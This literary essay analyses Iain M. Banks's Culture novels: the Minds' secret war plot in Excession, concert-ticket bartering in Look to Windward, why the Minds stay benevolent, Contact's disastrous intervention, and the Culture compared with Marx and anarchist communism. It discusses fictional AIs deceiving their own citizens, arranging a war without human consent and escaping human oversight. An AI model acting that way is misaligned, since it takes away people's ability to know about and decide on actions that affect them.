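The novel gives plenty of evidence for the first step. Once the Affront had learned enough genetics, one of their first acts was to alter their females to feel only pain and fear during sex. The Affront's victims could not vote in the Culture or leave the Affront, and had no reason to care whether their rescuers had followed proper procedure.

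The evidence for the second step is less certain. The Attitude Adjuster reflects that the Affront's joviality is partly a happy accident and partly an act, and that "their cruelty was the point". But this is a conspirator's opinion of the people it is betraying. Genar-Hofoen, who has lived with them, likes them so much that he asks to become one, and the Culture grants his wish at the end of the book. This doesn't prove that the Affront could change, but it shows that at least one person who knew them well thought they were more than monsters.

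The plotters were least careful about the third step, because they used the Excession as bait when no Mind knew what it was or what would provoke it. They may have been right that the Culture would beat the Affront, but an ordinary war near an ordinary planet would have been much less risky.

The conspiring Minds needed a trick in the last two steps because they wanted to protect the Culture's reputation. A power that cared only about the victims could have attacked openly and accepted that others would hate it for a while. The Minds also meant to deceive the Culture's own people. When the majority voted to fight the Idirans, the pacifists had time to declare themselves neutral. Citizens can use their right to leave before a war only if they know that somebody is planning one, and this time they would have thought that the Affront had attacked without warning.

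The plotters may not have acted purely out of pity. A reader's review on Worlds Without End suggests that they wanted a war because the Affront's values might eventually contaminate the Culture. That would be a much weaker reason for deceiving everybody, since the Culture was in no obvious danger from a species it found repulsive.

Readers can easily side with Minds against such enemies. The blog post *Excess & Accessibility* quotes a complaint by the novelist Adam Roberts (not the scholar who interviewed Banks) that readers never see themselves in the genocidal soldier or the Affront. "We're a Mind, obviously," he writes, and he thinks this encourages self-satisfaction. The post replies that Banks knew about the smugness and built it into the Culture. The novel supports this, because one ship, the Anticipation Of A New Lover's Arrival, makes much the same criticism of its fellow Minds. According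 to TV Tropes, the ship compares them to kings of old, fighting over treasure as soon as something rare appears.

Still, the Affront went on torturing their victims after the other Minds stopped the plot, and anyone who is glad it failed has to accept that.

### A hidden oligarchy, or rivals who watch each other?

Kirkus Reviews described the Culture in 1996 as "subtly controlled" by its Minds, and *Excession* strongly supports that description. A Contact ship lies to the public in the first few pages. An unelected group takes over, a few Minds arrange a war, and another has a private fleet. Nobody proposes a vote on any of it. On this reading, the referendums are a show that keeps people happy while the Minds decide everything important.

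The novel also supports a less sinister reading, in which many Minds share power and watch one another. A clique in full control would not have needed to deceive other ships, but these plotters had to work through a supposed traitor and hide their purpose from their peers, some of whom suspected them anyway. One warship was ready to die to stop the stolen fleet, another ship told its colleagues directly that they were behaving like greedy kings, and the conspiracy failed.

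These readings are compatible, because oligarchs often watch one another closely. The nobles of medieval Venice created the Council of Ten in 1310, after some of them had tried to overthrow the government. In 1355 the council had the city's head of state beheaded for plotting a coup. The council checked ambitious nobles effectively, but ordinary Venetians had no part in it. The Minds in *Excession* check one another in a similar way, and no human uncovers the plot or judges the plotters.

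The Minds in the novel don't rig ballots or ignore their results, so calling the referendums a show goes too far. Rumpala (2012), in *Artificial intelligences and political organization*, describes a civilisation based on anarchist principles in which intelligent machines are "largely responsible" for handling community affairs. In such a civilisation, votes on parks and cable cars can be genuine even though questions of war never reach the voters, because only the machines know those questions exist.

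The Minds' checks on one another also depended on luck. Suspicion alone did not prevent the theft of the fleet or the start of the war. The war finally became hopeless because the Sleeper Service, a ship that happened to oppose it, had a secret arsenal of 80,000 warships. If the ship had agreed with the plotters about the Affront, they would have had those warships as well.

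## What stays scarce: Look to Windward, 2000

There was only one Excession, and several Minds behaved badly over it. In *Look to Windward*, the ordinary people of Masaq' Orbital also want something unique, a concert.

Ziller, a Chelgrian composer living in exile, has written a symphony called *Expiring Light* for the dead of the Idiran War. Its premiere coincides with the arrival at Masaq' of light from a star that exploded during the war, centuries earlier. The stadium, the Bowl, is a kilometre across but cannot hold everyone who wants to come. Anyone without a seat can attend virtually for free and miss no detail. The Culture's simulations are so good that they include artificial cues to remind people that they aren't real.

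Plenty of people still want to be there in person. The Hub's avatar reports that, to get tickets, they are inviting people they can't stand to dinner, booking deep-space cruises with them and even agreeing to go camping. Some have traded sexual favours, altered their looks, begun to change sex to please a lover, or agreed to pregnancies. Some of these trades have effects that long outlast a dinner, since a child conceived for a ticket may live for four centuries.

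Alan Jacobs, in The New Atlantis, and Hellerstein (2024), in *Dear Iain Banks 2*, both write that the people of Masaq' reinvent money. The avatar is slightly more careful in the passage that JLW (2016) quotes on the blog Economic Science Fiction. It says that people have moved past barter to transferable promises of future favours, which "sounds remarkably like money". JLW calls this a "partial" reinvention, which seems right.

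### How a dinner becomes money

Seats would stay scarce even if the Hub built a bigger stadium, as it presumably could, because people in the back row of a stadium ten kilometres wide would gain little over watching from home. A second performance wouldn't solve the problem either, because it would not be the premiere or coincide with the new light in the sky. If the Bowl held a million people on an Orbital of fifty billion, and one resident in a thousand wanted to go, fifty people would compete for every seat.

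Free copies don't satisfy these people, because they want the real experience. Banks writes that nearly everyone occasionally finds "an almost inestimable cachet" in experiencing something for real, without any "contemptible virtuality stuff". Jacobs concludes that perfect simulation makes reality more desirable, and so brings scarcity back. This doesn't seem to happen with objects. Nobody aboard Li's ship wanted his enormous diamond, although buyers on Earth pay more for natural diamonds than for synthetic ones.

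Once seats are scarce, people start to barter, which is awkward. Suppose Anna has a spare ticket and wants somebody to go camping with her. Ben wants the ticket but hates camping. Carla likes camping and already has a ticket, but would love Ben to cook for her. No two of them can make a deal. But Ben can write a note promising dinner to whoever holds it, and give it to Anna for her ticket. Anna gives the note to Carla for going camping with her, and Carla exchanges it for her dinner. Ben's note has paid for a camping trip he had no part in, as money could.

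JLW describes the episode as a "sexually liberal" version of the commodity theory, in which people settle on something everybody will accept because barter is inconvenient. The theory's usual examples are goods such as salt or silver, but the people of Masaq' seem to be trading promises, so their money looks more like credit.

Credit of this kind would have trouble spreading. The Culture has no court to make Ben keep his promise to cook, so the only penalty for breaking it is gossip. The promises also differ in quality, since an evening with a witty person is worth more than one with a dull person. Farrell (2003), in *The economics of abundance*, explains the difficulty using an argument from the economist Mancur Olson. Social goods can't be divided into units as grain can, because below a certain amount they become something else, as when a little friendship is only acquaintance. It would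 therefore be hard to say how many camping trips equal one pregnancy. Without an agreed rate, the people of Masaq' trade favours actively but don't yet have a currency.

### Other ways to fill the Bowl

Hellerstein calls money "a relatively civilized way to ration scarcity" and says the alternatives seem to be brute force, connections or tradition. He leaves out several gentler methods, each of which has drawbacks.

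| Method | Who gets in | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Trading favours | People whose company or promises others want | Unpopular people lose, and some people do things they would otherwise refuse |
| A lottery | Anyone lucky | Some seats go to people who hardly care |
| A queue | The most patient people | Hours of waiting that do nobody any good |
| Need | People with the strongest claim, such as mourners | Somebody has to judge the claims, and applicants have a reason to exaggerate |
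| The Hub's choice | Whoever the Hub thinks should go | Everyone else knows who turned them down, and has a reason to flatter the Hub |

A lottery doesn't prevent the trade, even though it looks fairest. If Ben wins a seat but would be just as happy at home, and Anna badly wants to go, both gain when he swaps his seat for a favour from her. The Hub could stop this by putting a name on every ticket, but then Ben couldn't give his ticket to his sister either.

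Allocating seats by need makes more sense for a memorial than for most concerts. But the light from the battle took so long to reach Masaq' that hardly any human who lost someone in it would still be alive to claim a seat.

The Hub could also give every resident the same number of points each year to bid for crowded events. People who cared most about Ziller could spend all their points on seeing him, and charm would not help anyone get in. The points would be a literal ration book, which is close to what Banks said a cheque book really is. They would also be a kind of money, though everyone would start with the same amount. The trade in favours is less equal because a delightful dinner companion has far more to offer than a dull one, and personality may be the main form of wealth left in a society where people can have almost any face or body.

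### Winning, and being wanted

Farrell was reporting from a science-fiction convention in Toronto, where a panel more or less agreed that material abundance would lead people to compete for status through positional goods. The economist Fred Hirsch introduced this term in the 1970s for goods whose value depends on a person's standing relative to others. In the purest case, people value something because others lack it. Will Wilkinson, commenting on Farrell's essay, gives the examples of being the most popular rock star and having the biggest apartment overlooking Central Park. Only one person at a time can have either, however much people can manufacture.

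Whether a ticket to the premiere is such a good depends on why someone wants it. A person who loves hearing an orchestra in the open air would be just as happy if everyone else could come too, but a person who mainly wants to say that he was there would value his seat less. Banks's word "cachet" suggests that many people on Masaq' want to be able to say they were there, and more seats would not satisfy them.

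Victory is positional, since one player can win only if another loses. In *The Player of Games*, Gurgeh also misses having something to lose. He complains to his old friend, the drone Chamlis, that a foreign betting game is much less enjoyable in a society without money or possessions. Chamlis asks whether it is enjoyable to lose one's house, titles and perhaps children. In the passage that Norman quotes, Chamlis tells him that he wants something he can't have, and that "the true gambler needs the excitement of potential loss". Gurgeh later cheats in pursuit of his unique triumph and finds that he does have something to lose.

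The Culture can't supply enough fame for everybody, so it discourages people from wanting it. According to *Excession*, people in the Culture at worst regard a famous artist's ambition as insecurity and "a rather childish desire to show off". This reduces competition for fame without creating more of it. It doesn't work on everyone, as Gurgeh shows.

He also wants Yay, a friend who keeps turning him down. She tells him she feels he wants to take her "like a piece, like an area", as if she were part of a game. Jacobs points out that the Culture could no doubt simulate sex with her convincingly, but that Gurgeh would despise it. He wants her to want him, so no method of allocation would help either. A lottery for Yay would be monstrous, and payment would not make her want him, even if she accepted it.

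Rich Puchalsky, another of Farrell's commenters, suggested that machines able to attend to millions of people at once might make even attention plentiful. Maureen replied that attention from a machine programmed to give it is meaningless, because the machine has no free will. Her objection is weaker against a Mind, which is a person with its own opinions and can find somebody tiresome. The Hub can therefore give everyone on Masaq' real company. But people usually want a lover or a close friend to prefer them to others, and a Hub talking to billions can't do that for everyone.

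### The urge not to feel useless

In *Excession*, Contact's members have more prestige than even the most talented artists, who don't enjoy quite the same "hallowed light". Norman finds no sign that Contact imposes special entry requirements, so its places may not be scarce. Special Circumstances, however, needs particular abilities. Gurgeh believed his blackmailer's story of expulsion, so he evidently knew that the section turns some people away and that those it rejects may mind very much.

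Contact matters even to people who will never join it, because its good works satisfy "the urge not to feel useless", the one desire the Culture cannot meet by itself. According to the appendix to *Consider Phlebas*, machines feel this urge as much as humans do, and Contact's work is the only justification for the easy life everyone else enjoys.

Usefulness is not positional, since one person can be useful without making another less so. It is scarce in the Culture because being useful usually requires somebody who needs help, and abundance has removed most of that need.

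Heath argues that hobbies can't replace work, which gives most people their main sense of achievement. Without work, he says, everything becomes a hobby that a person could drop without making any difference. He compares life in the Culture to the utopia in *The Grasshopper*, a 1978 book by the philosopher Bernard Suits, where nothing is scarce and playing games becomes the essential activity.

Heath goes too far in treating everything outside paid work as optional. If a father stopped bothering with his daughter, it would make a great difference to her, even if a drone fed and taught her well. Ziller's music is a harder case, since Minds could compose at least as well, yet the crowd on Masaq' is competing to hear Ziller. If people value a work partly because a particular person made it, that person is useful in a way that a better machine can't replace. But few people have an eager audience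 of millions, and the rest of the Culture has to be useful to family and friends, or take pride in what Contact does on its behalf.

Other people suffer for that pride when Contact makes a mistake. Its interference among the Chelgrians led to the civil war behind the novel's plot. Damnjanović compares the Culture's use of Contact as an outlet for its restless citizens with a remark by the political theorist Francis Fukuyama. Fukuyama thought it was probably healthy for liberal democracies to have poorer and more violent countries absorb their ambitious people, but he doubted whether it was good for those countries. Contact's success would also create a problem for the Culture, because if every civilisation became as comfortable as the Culture, nobody would be left to help.

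### Money without poverty

According to JLW, the persistence of money in the series "suggests a failure to fully erase" it. Jacobs goes further and suggests there may be no such thing as a society without scarcity, meaning one "without loss or longing".

Jacobs is right about longing, but money would not satisfy much of it. Gurgeh cannot buy Yay's love or an honest victory, because paying for either would turn it into something else. A person could pay for the chance to help somebody, as volunteers on Earth sometimes do, but the payment would not create anyone who needed help. Seats and land are among the few scarce things in the novels that people can hand over, so money would be useful for these. The Culture already settles some disputes over land by voting, as it did with the cable cars on Masaq'.

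The concert tickets weaken the broadest version of the Culture's claim, that it has no money because it has enough of everything. The narrower claim, that it has enough of everything factories can make, still holds, because nobody on Masaq' needs a ticket to eat, keep a home or see a doctor. Someone who fails to get one has the same house as before and can still hear every note. Banks's saying that money implies poverty is therefore not quite true of the concert, where something like money appears among people who are not poor.

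On Earth, people object to the sale of sex or pregnancy largely because the seller may be desperate. Nobody on Masaq' is poor enough to be desperate in that way, so the remaining worry is that trading things may spoil them. The avatar does not seem worried, and calls the whole business "romantically barbaric".

The situation might be less amusing if the goods were more important. Hellerstein asks how the Culture decides which AI runs which Orbital, since there are only so many Orbitals. Puchalsky thinks Banks avoids the problem of positional goods by giving Minds all the leadership jobs and assuming that they don't share the human appetite for power. That removes humans from the competition, but the jobs are still scarce. *Look to Windward* shows one way a Mind gets such a job. Before the Hub of Masaq' ends its own life, it makes sure that a successor of its choosing will look after the Orbital.

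## Why the Minds are good, and why the novels never say, 1994 to 2012

The Masaq' Hub provided for its residents before it died because it cared what happened to them, and nobody could have forced it to. Most Minds in the series seem to care about the people who live with them, but Banks never fully explained why. The partial explanations in his essay and novels, and the ones readers have added, account fairly well for how kindness might last among the Minds, but much less well for how it began.

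### What the designers ask for

For nearly all the Culture's history, other AIs have designed its AIs. In the 1994 essay, Banks wrote that they do this "within very broad parameters", so that a new AI will want to live, experience and understand, and will enjoy its own thoughts.

All these wishes concern the machine's own life, so they don't ensure that it will treat others well. A machine that enjoys existing has no obvious reason to resent its makers, and one that wants to understand the galaxy will be busy for a very long time. But curiosity can also lead to harm. A butterfly collector kills the butterflies he studies, and the Grey Area, which must be among the most curious ships in the Culture, reads other beings' minds.

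Banks also relied on curiosity to answer a common fear about intelligent machines. A von Neumann machine builds copies of itself and, if nothing stopped it, could turn the whole universe into copies. Banks asked, "where is the fun in that?" He thought an AI would find the idea mad and, worse, boring, because a uniform universe would have nothing left to discover.

The argument from boredom works only for machines that are already curious. A machine that wanted only to copy itself would not find the copies dull. Banks partly conceded this. He wrote that outbreaks of such machines do occur now and then, probably by accident, and that cleverer beings deal with them by altering the machine's software and making friends with it. Boredom also gives any particular person little protection, because a Mind that valued humans only for their variety might decide that a few million were enough.

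### The perfect AIs that leave

*Look to Windward* contains a short history of how civilisations build AIs. In the passage Fetlińska quotes, AIs "reflect the civilisational demeanour of their source species", so they always keep some of their makers' character. Several civilisations tried to avoid this by building AIs with none of their own morality or values. These "perfect AIs" Sublimed almost immediately. In *Look to Windward by Iain M. Banks* (2013), Abigail Nussbaum quotes the same passage's remark that the Culture, "more or less alone", took their Subliming as almost a personal insult.

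The passage suggests an argument for the Minds' goodness:

1. An AI without inherited values leaves the material universe almost at once.
2. The Minds have stayed, so they must have inherited values from somebody.
3. The people who founded the Culture had good values.
4. So the Minds have good values too.

The first two steps explain why the AIs that characters meet in the novels have values at all. The third needs separate support, because AIs can inherit bad values as well as good ones. If the Affront built AIs, those AIs would presumably inherit the Affront's values.

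The novel also gives makers a selfish reason to be careful, since they would not benefit from creating something far cleverer than themselves that "loathed" them. That is true, but wanting a safe result doesn't guarantee one, just as bridges sometimes fall down even though their engineers wanted them to stand. A civilisation that avoided being hated might still end up with machines that were indifferent to it, or that loved their makers and despised everybody else.

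The perfect AIs also count against the idea that any sufficiently intelligent being will become good, since they are presumably very intelligent and leave without helping anyone. In his 2010 interview with Roberts, Banks said Subliming was "ultimately" a selfish act, and that the Culture had put it off to make the material universe a better place. This may be why the Culture feels insulted. If the most impartial minds anyone can build always leave, then staying to do good seems to come from upbringing rather than reason.

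Yet in the same interview Banks called empathy and altruism "sentient values" rather than human ones, as though thinking beings in general might share them, although the perfect AIs evidently don't hold them long enough to act on them.

### The first machines

If each generation of Minds takes after the AIs that designed it, the first generation still needs an explanation. Banks wrote in the essay that the Culture's formation was an untold story, more troubled than its later manner suggests and too complicated to tell there. When Roberts asked how much conflict there had been, Banks answered, "A lot, probably. I've never worked it out." He had left the period open in case he wanted to set a book in it, but suspected that only the mature Culture really interested him.

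The essay does contain one clue. The Culture developed AI at about the same time as it moved into space, and at first its humans and machines worked together to survive. Shared danger could have made them allies, but it doesn't explain why the machines stayed loyal once they no longer needed the humans.

Boris the Brave proposes that the Culture has "value lock-in", meaning that the values of its founding Minds became permanent. This would explain the Minds' loyalty, but only if each generation passed on its values very reliably. Suppose the Minds design a new generation every century, with a 1 per cent chance each time that the new Minds don't care about humans and pass on their indifference. After nine thousand years, or ninety generations, the chance that Minds still care is 0.99⁹⁰, or about 40 per cent. The Culture improves those odds by having older AIs redesign, restrict or exile faulty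 new ones, which works as long as most of the older ones are sound.

Even perfect copying would not explain where the original values came from. If machines take after their makers, the makers must have been unusually decent, and Banks simply assumed that they were. He knew this was a lot to ask. Near the end of the essay he joked that readers who could accept a humanoid species with "no real greed, paranoia, stupidity, fanaticism or bigotry" should wait until they reached his invented physics.

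### How a Mind might stay kind

Other explanations concern a Mind's life after its designers have finished with it. One is the urge not to feel useless, which machines share with humans in *Consider Phlebas*. A Hub with that urge would have billions of people to help, which could explain why it is so attentive. But a Mind could also feel useful by keeping people helpless. Banks had partly changed his account by 1994, when he wrote that the desire to experience "largely" replaces the need to feel useful in the Culture's AIs. If so, usefulness explains much less about them.

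Fetlińska thinks that Minds respect humans because the two have so much in common, including strong emotions, dependence on a body and a love of stories. She quotes a Mind in *Excession* that calls getting to know its passengers a duty and says that a Mind doing this soon develops a fascination with people, "if you don't possess it originally". That condition implies that a Mind might start out with no particular interest in humans and develop one through the work. Ships then gossip about whose careers flourished and whose relationships failed.

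This is the most promising explanation because it is about humans in particular, but it has limits. The same Mind admits that it does "the polite minimum" for some passengers, and a drone in the novel can't stand "the squidgy great slow lumps" at all. Understanding people's feelings is also useful to a torturer. The Grey Area could not have made the old soldier's punishment so terrible without understanding what his victims had felt.

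Kindness also takes a Mind little effort, though this doesn't fully explain why Minds are kind. Running a habitat takes up little of a Mind's attention, and Minds spend much of their spare time inventing universes with different physical laws. They therefore have no need to take anything from humans, and their generosity never becomes a burden. But neglecting humans would take even less effort. Most people could feed the ants in their garden for pennies a year, and hardly anyone does. Nor does ease explain why a Mind would make a great sacrifice, and Fetlińska notes that some Minds say they would die to protect the humans in their care.

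Finally, Minds watch and shame one another, as they do during the conspiracy in *Excession* (1996). This helps explain why a Mind with bad inclinations usually behaves itself among decent ones, but not why most Minds are decent. If most Minds considered humans a waste of matter, the same pressure would make an outcast of any Mind that was kind to them.

### "Smarter and more decent"

Banks was not very interested in settling the matter. When Roberts asked whether he followed the scientific debates about AI, he said he strongly suspected AI was inevitable, barring catastrophes, so there was no point in arguing whether it was possible. He compared the doubters to engineers who had once decided that no rocket could carry its own weight into orbit, because they had not thought of building rockets in stages. He said debates about what AI would be like were "jumping the gun" and, though they might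 help people prepare, too speculative to be of much use.

The rocket comparison applies only to the argument about whether AI is possible. Someone who is sure that a rocket will fly has more reason to ask beforehand where it will come down. A 2019 article in UnHerd drew that conclusion from Banks's books, arguing that superintelligent machines would be sovereign, so people need to ensure that such machines are on their side, as the Minds are.

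Banks told Roberts that humanity might stumble into utopia, possibly by inventing AIs "that are smarter and more decent than we are". He added that people would have to let them "be themselves", which he called a big ask. These hopes are hard to reconcile with *Look to Windward*. If AIs take after their makers, ours would inherit the tribalism and selfishness Banks saw in people, and letting them be themselves would be dangerous. He could have replied that people sometimes pass on ideals they fail to live up to, as many parents do.

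The missing explanation for why the Minds are good would be a gap in an argument, but a novelist can ask readers to accept a premise without a reason. Readers of *The Player of Games* accept the engine that takes Gurgeh to Azad, though Banks could not have built it. A commentator quoted on an archived web page, *The Culture*, treats the Minds in the same way. On this view Banks "knew what he was doing", because a liberal anarchy was possible only if he took what is best in humans and put it beyond corruption, and therefore beyond human control. Banks can then explore what people would do with their lives under such Minds, and how such a society should treat its neighbours.

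This is mostly right, but Banks did not treat AI as pure invention. In the essay he contrasted it with faster-than-light travel, which he had made up, and called AI probably inevitable. He was more cautious about how it would behave, and his claim was modest enough to need little support. He wrote that real AIs might refuse to have anything to do with their creators, but that it was "quite possible" they would agree to help, and that their designers might be able to encourage this.

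The missing explanation matters when someone treats the Culture as a reason to expect kind machines. Boucher and McAvan think technology leaders are drawn to the series partly because they trust in AI's potential to be benevolent. The books can show those leaders a result worth wanting, but Banks never described how it came about.

### Five billion dead

Good Minds can still make terrible mistakes, and *Look to Windward* is about the consequences of one. The Chelgrians evolved from predators and had lived under a strict caste system for thousands of years. Contact secretly manipulated their politics until a low-caste politician won high office and began to reform the system. The lower castes gained control of the military and used it to take revenge. By Nussbaum's count, five billion Chelgrians died in the war that followed, which ended only after the Culture admitted its part.

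Some Chelgrians who had already Sublimed run a heaven for the recorded personalities of the dead. They refuse to admit those killed in the war until an equal number of Culture people have died. Quilan, a former soldier whose wife was killed in the fighting, therefore comes to Masaq' to destroy its Hub. This would kill about a tenth of the Orbital's fifty billion people, one for every Chelgrian killed in the war. The Hub finds out and prevents the massacre.

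Alan Jacobs, in The New Atlantis, asks why such wise Minds failed to foresee the war, and finds no answer in the book. He suspects that they are good at predicting people who speak the Culture's language and use its drugs, but much worse at predicting anyone else. Huyler, a dead Chelgrian general whose personality travels inside Quilan's head, thinks the Culture has grown so blasé that it uses as few resources as possible when it interferes, in search of "a sort of mathematical elegance". Huyler is an enemy helping to carry out a mass murder, but his accusation is plausible because Banks himself had described the Culture's economic ideal as "minimally wasteful elegance". Pursuing that ideal is dangerous in a revolution, even if it does no harm in the design of an Orbital.

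A very detailed simulation of Chelgrian society might have given some warning. Boris the Brave counts the Minds' choice not to simulate sentient beings, though they can, among their inconsistencies. But there is an obvious moral reason for it. The Culture treats machines as persons, so it could hardly deny that a simulated Chelgrian who thinks and suffers is a person too. A simulation accurate enough to predict five billion deaths would then cause five billion deaths, and Contact would have to repeat it for every policy it wanted to compare. If the Minds refuse to do this, their refusal may explain some of their mistakes.

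The Hub of Masaq' shows that a Mind can feel remorse. It fought in the Idiran War, lost its twin, and still mourns. It chooses to die when the light from that war reaches Masaq', and Quilan dies with it. Nussbaum argues that the Minds interfere abroad for the sake of the Culture's humans and then have to live with the results. Humans soon get over a disaster or die within a few centuries, while a Mind understands exactly what it did and keeps remembering it.

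### The defence by statistics

Huyler also asks whether anyone in the Culture has even suggested disbanding Contact after the war. Banks would not have wanted them to. When Roberts suggested that the Chelgrian disaster showed the statistical approach was fundamentally flawed, Banks replied that it only proved "you'll never get it right every time". The Culture was horrified, admitted its fault and added the failure to its statistics, which would make later interventions "less risk-keen". Banks also stressed that such a failure was nearly unique.

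The size of the failures matters as well as their rarity. Suppose Contact intervenes a thousand times, succeeding 999 times and saving ten million lives each time, but failing once and killing five billion people. It has still saved 4.99 billion more people than it killed. But if each success saves only five million, the single failure kills more people than all the successes save.

Contact also needs to know what would have happened if it had stayed away, and it uses control groups such as Earth to find out. The caste system was killing people before the Culture arrived. Nussbaum thinks the Chelgrians would never have changed by themselves, especially with their Sublimed enforcing the castes from heaven. If she is right, leaving them alone would also have led to deaths, perhaps for thousands of years.

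Statistics can help a well-meaning Mind do good more reliably, but they cannot make it well-meaning. According to a piece on *The Hydrogen Sonata* at the blog Duck of Minerva, the Culture finds the Sublime rather embarrassing because it lies beyond reason, and its Minds prefer questions they can test, such as whether an intervention is likely to produce positive results. To test that, they must already have decided which results are positive. A conqueror could keep equally careful records of which invasions succeeded. Nobody asked the Chelgrians what risk they were willing to run, however good the Culture's figures were.

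### The assassin that stayed to watch

At the end of *Look to Windward*, the Culture sends an assassin to kill a Chelgrian who had worked as a sort of hit man for its enemies. The assassin is an artificial "terror weapon", at least partly sentient, which takes the shape of a Chelgrian female. It tortures him to death, then stays for a while to look at his body in the ocean.

Jacobs points out that nobody else sees the killing. A public killing might deter others from attacking the Culture, but this one can't unless the Culture reveals the details. He wonders whether Banks was careless, or was enjoying himself too much, or meant to suggest that something had gone wrong in Special Circumstances. Banks gives no reason for the torture, so readers can't tell whether a Mind ordered it or the weapon did it for its own satisfaction.

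This killing is harder to excuse than the war, although it harmed one man rather than billions. The Minds did not intend the war, and better information might have prevented it, but whoever was responsible for the torture knew what it would do to the victim.

The killing also helps test the explanations for the Minds' kindness. If Minds were kind only because kindness takes them so little effort, they should have killed the Chelgrian quickly, which would have taken no more effort. Attachment to the people they live with would better explain why the Hub protects every resident of Masaq' while the Culture tortures an enemy far away. But attachment does not explain Contact's efforts to help complete strangers. Those would require the principles that Banks gave the Minds without saying where they came from.

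## The Culture measured against Marx and anarchist communism

People in the Culture get what they need without paying or working for it. When Ken MacLeod first heard Banks describe such a society, he told Banks it was communism in Marx's sense. Marx and the anarchist communists had both described moneyless societies in the nineteenth century, in enough detail to compare with the Culture, but they expected people to run these societies, whereas Minds run the Culture.

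### Marx's two phases

Marx's *Critique of the Gotha Programme*, his 1875 comments on the draft programme of a German workers' party, divides communism into two phases. In the first, society has just emerged from capitalism. It owns the means of production (the land, factories and machines) in common, but goods are still scarce. Each worker receives a certificate for the hours he has worked, minus a deduction for things like new machinery, schools and people who cannot work. He exchanges it for goods that took the same amount of labour to make.

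Marx knew this would be unfair. Suppose two bakers each work 40 hours and society deducts ten. Each can take goods worth 30 hours of labour. If one lives alone and the other supports three children, the first has all 30 hours' worth for himself, while the second has seven and a half for each member of the family. A stronger baker who can work longer also gets more. Marx thought these defects were inevitable at this stage.

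They disappear in what Marx called the higher phase of communism, where people contribute by ability and receive by need. He thought this would be possible only when people were no longer tied for life to one narrow occupation or divided into mental and manual workers. They would also have to want work for its own sake, and production would have to grow enough to supply everyone.

The Culture easily meets the condition about production. It is less clear that its people work in the way Marx had in mind, since Banks described human labour there as "indistinguishable from play, or a hobby". *Monthly Review* describes Marx's scorn, in the *Grundrisse*, for Adam Smith's view of labour as a sacrifice of the worker's tranquillity, freedom and happiness. But Marx also denied there that free work could become mere amusement, and gave composing music as an example of free work that takes intense effort.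 Ziller's work on his symphony in *Look to Windward* would fit that description. The research of the scholar who wipes tables in *Use of Weapons* would too, although the table-wiping might not.

None of the books shows the Culture going through a phase of labour certificates. Damnjanović believes that planning was once its key principle, but she relies on Banks's remark that the Culture had "gone beyond even that", which need not mean that it ever had a planned economy.

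Marx's collaborator Friedrich Engels argued in *Anti-Dühring* that a state exists so that one class can hold another down. Once society takes over the means of production and classes disappear, he wrote, the state has nothing left to do and dies out, and "the government of persons is replaced by the administration of things". According to ABC-CLIO, he associated the idea with the French socialist Henri de Saint-Simon.

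A Hub that repairs a sea wall is plainly administering things. Administering things is harder to separate from governing people in the dispute over cable cars on Masaq', because whoever decides where the pylons go also decides whether the neighbours keep their wilderness.

### Firewood, water and concert seats

Anarchist communism is the doctrine that people should hold goods in common and distribute them freely, without a state or rulers. Baker writes in *What is Communism?* that in the 1870s anarchists such as Errico Malatesta and Carlo Cafiero independently arrived at much the same model as Marx. They disagreed with Marxists mainly about how to achieve it. Engels wanted workers to seize the state and use it to take over production, while the anarchists wanted to abolish the state at once. The Culture's founders instead left their states behind and went to live in space.

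The anarchist Peter Kropotkin took his rule for sharing goods from existing practice in villages and towns. In *The Conquest of Bread* (1892), he described how a peasant commune with plenty of firewood lets everyone take as much as they like, limited only by what the neighbours will think, but shares out scarce timber more carefully. Towns likewise let households use water freely except in a drought. His rule was "no stint or limit to what the community possesses in abundance", with rationing by need for whatever runs short, so that if a city had only five brace of partridge, they should go to the sick.

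Kropotkin's rule is that people may take as much as they want of what is abundant, while scarce goods are rationed, with priority for those in greatest need. The Culture follows the first half of this rule better than the second. Anyone can have a chair from the Hub, and only manners discourage people from asking for too many. Seats at Ziller's premiere were scarce, but the people of Masaq' traded favours for them instead of giving them to those with the greatest need. This departure from the rule may not matter much, since nobody needs a concert the way a convalescent needs food.

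Kropotkin also objected to the collectivists, socialists who proposed to pay people by their work. He thought peasants would no more give up their grain for labour notes than for the worthless paper money of the French Revolution. He accused the collectivists of preserving wages and representative government, which he saw as the two foundations of capitalist rule. The Culture has neither, so it fits his version of communism better than it fits Marx's first phase.

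Kropotkin was equally scornful of central planning. He thought it "wildly Utopian" for a government to list all the produce in France and order each district to deliver a certain amount to a certain station on a certain day, because country people would revolt. He trusted volunteers instead, and thought they could count all the food in a rebellious city within 24 hours. A Hub can coordinate production on a national scale without provoking a revolt, because its factories don't depend on farmers who must be ordered to deliver goods.

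By the time Banks started writing about the Culture, the American anarchist Murray Bookchin had reworked anarchist communism around automation. In *Post-Scarcity Anarchism*, Bookchin (1971) pointed to machines that make other machines and argued that technology could now end both poverty and most toil. His list of what an anarchist-communist society requires could almost describe the Culture: no private property, goods distributed by need, no buying and selling, and far less work, with people rotating between jobs.

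Bookchin warned that "post-scarcity" means more than having plenty of goods. Abundance must also free people from insecurity and domination. He thought hierarchy could easily survive under a planned economy and a "workers' state", and might even work better there because people would stop noticing it. This is a harder test than Marx's, because a classless society can still have some people, or some machines, giving the orders.

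### Damnjanović's six-point test

Damnjanović (2023) made the most systematic comparison of the Culture with Marx's communism. Marx never fully described communism, so she used the six features that Ollman (1977), in *Marx's Vision of Communism*, pieced together from Marx's writings. She found that the Culture has five of them.

| Feature of communism | Damnjanović's verdict and reasons | A difficulty |
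|---|---|---|
| People are able and willing to do different kinds of work | Yes: nobody has to work, and education never ends | No amount of education lets a human do a Mind's job |
| Activity with and for others is their main motive | No: the Culture is extremely individualistic | Many citizens want to be useful |
| Private property has gone | Yes: Li loses interest in his diamond, and Gurgeh cannot see how anyone could own a planet | It is unclear who owns the ships |
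| People consciously control nature | Yes: they live in artificial worlds with endless energy | Minds exercise most of this control |
| There is no coercion, punishment or state | Yes: the Culture has no laws, fixed territory or formal government | Slap-drones use force |
| Divisions by nation, race, class, family and place have gone | Yes: people can change their bodies, and Orbitals combine town and country | Humans and Minds remain very unequal |

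She supports her one "no" with an observation by Paul Kincaid that the individual always matters most in Banks's political writing, ahead of party, community and family. That observation is about what Banks valued, but the test is about what motivates people in the Culture. Valuing individuals also does not make a society less Marxist. Kandiyali (2014) reads Marx himself as an ethical individualist who thought society's ultimate purpose was for individuals to realise themselves.

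The books give mixed evidence about motives, so "partly" would be a fairer answer than "no". Culture artists work mainly for their own satisfaction, and Gurgeh wants to win. But Contact has more prestige than art, and many citizens share the urge not to feel useless.

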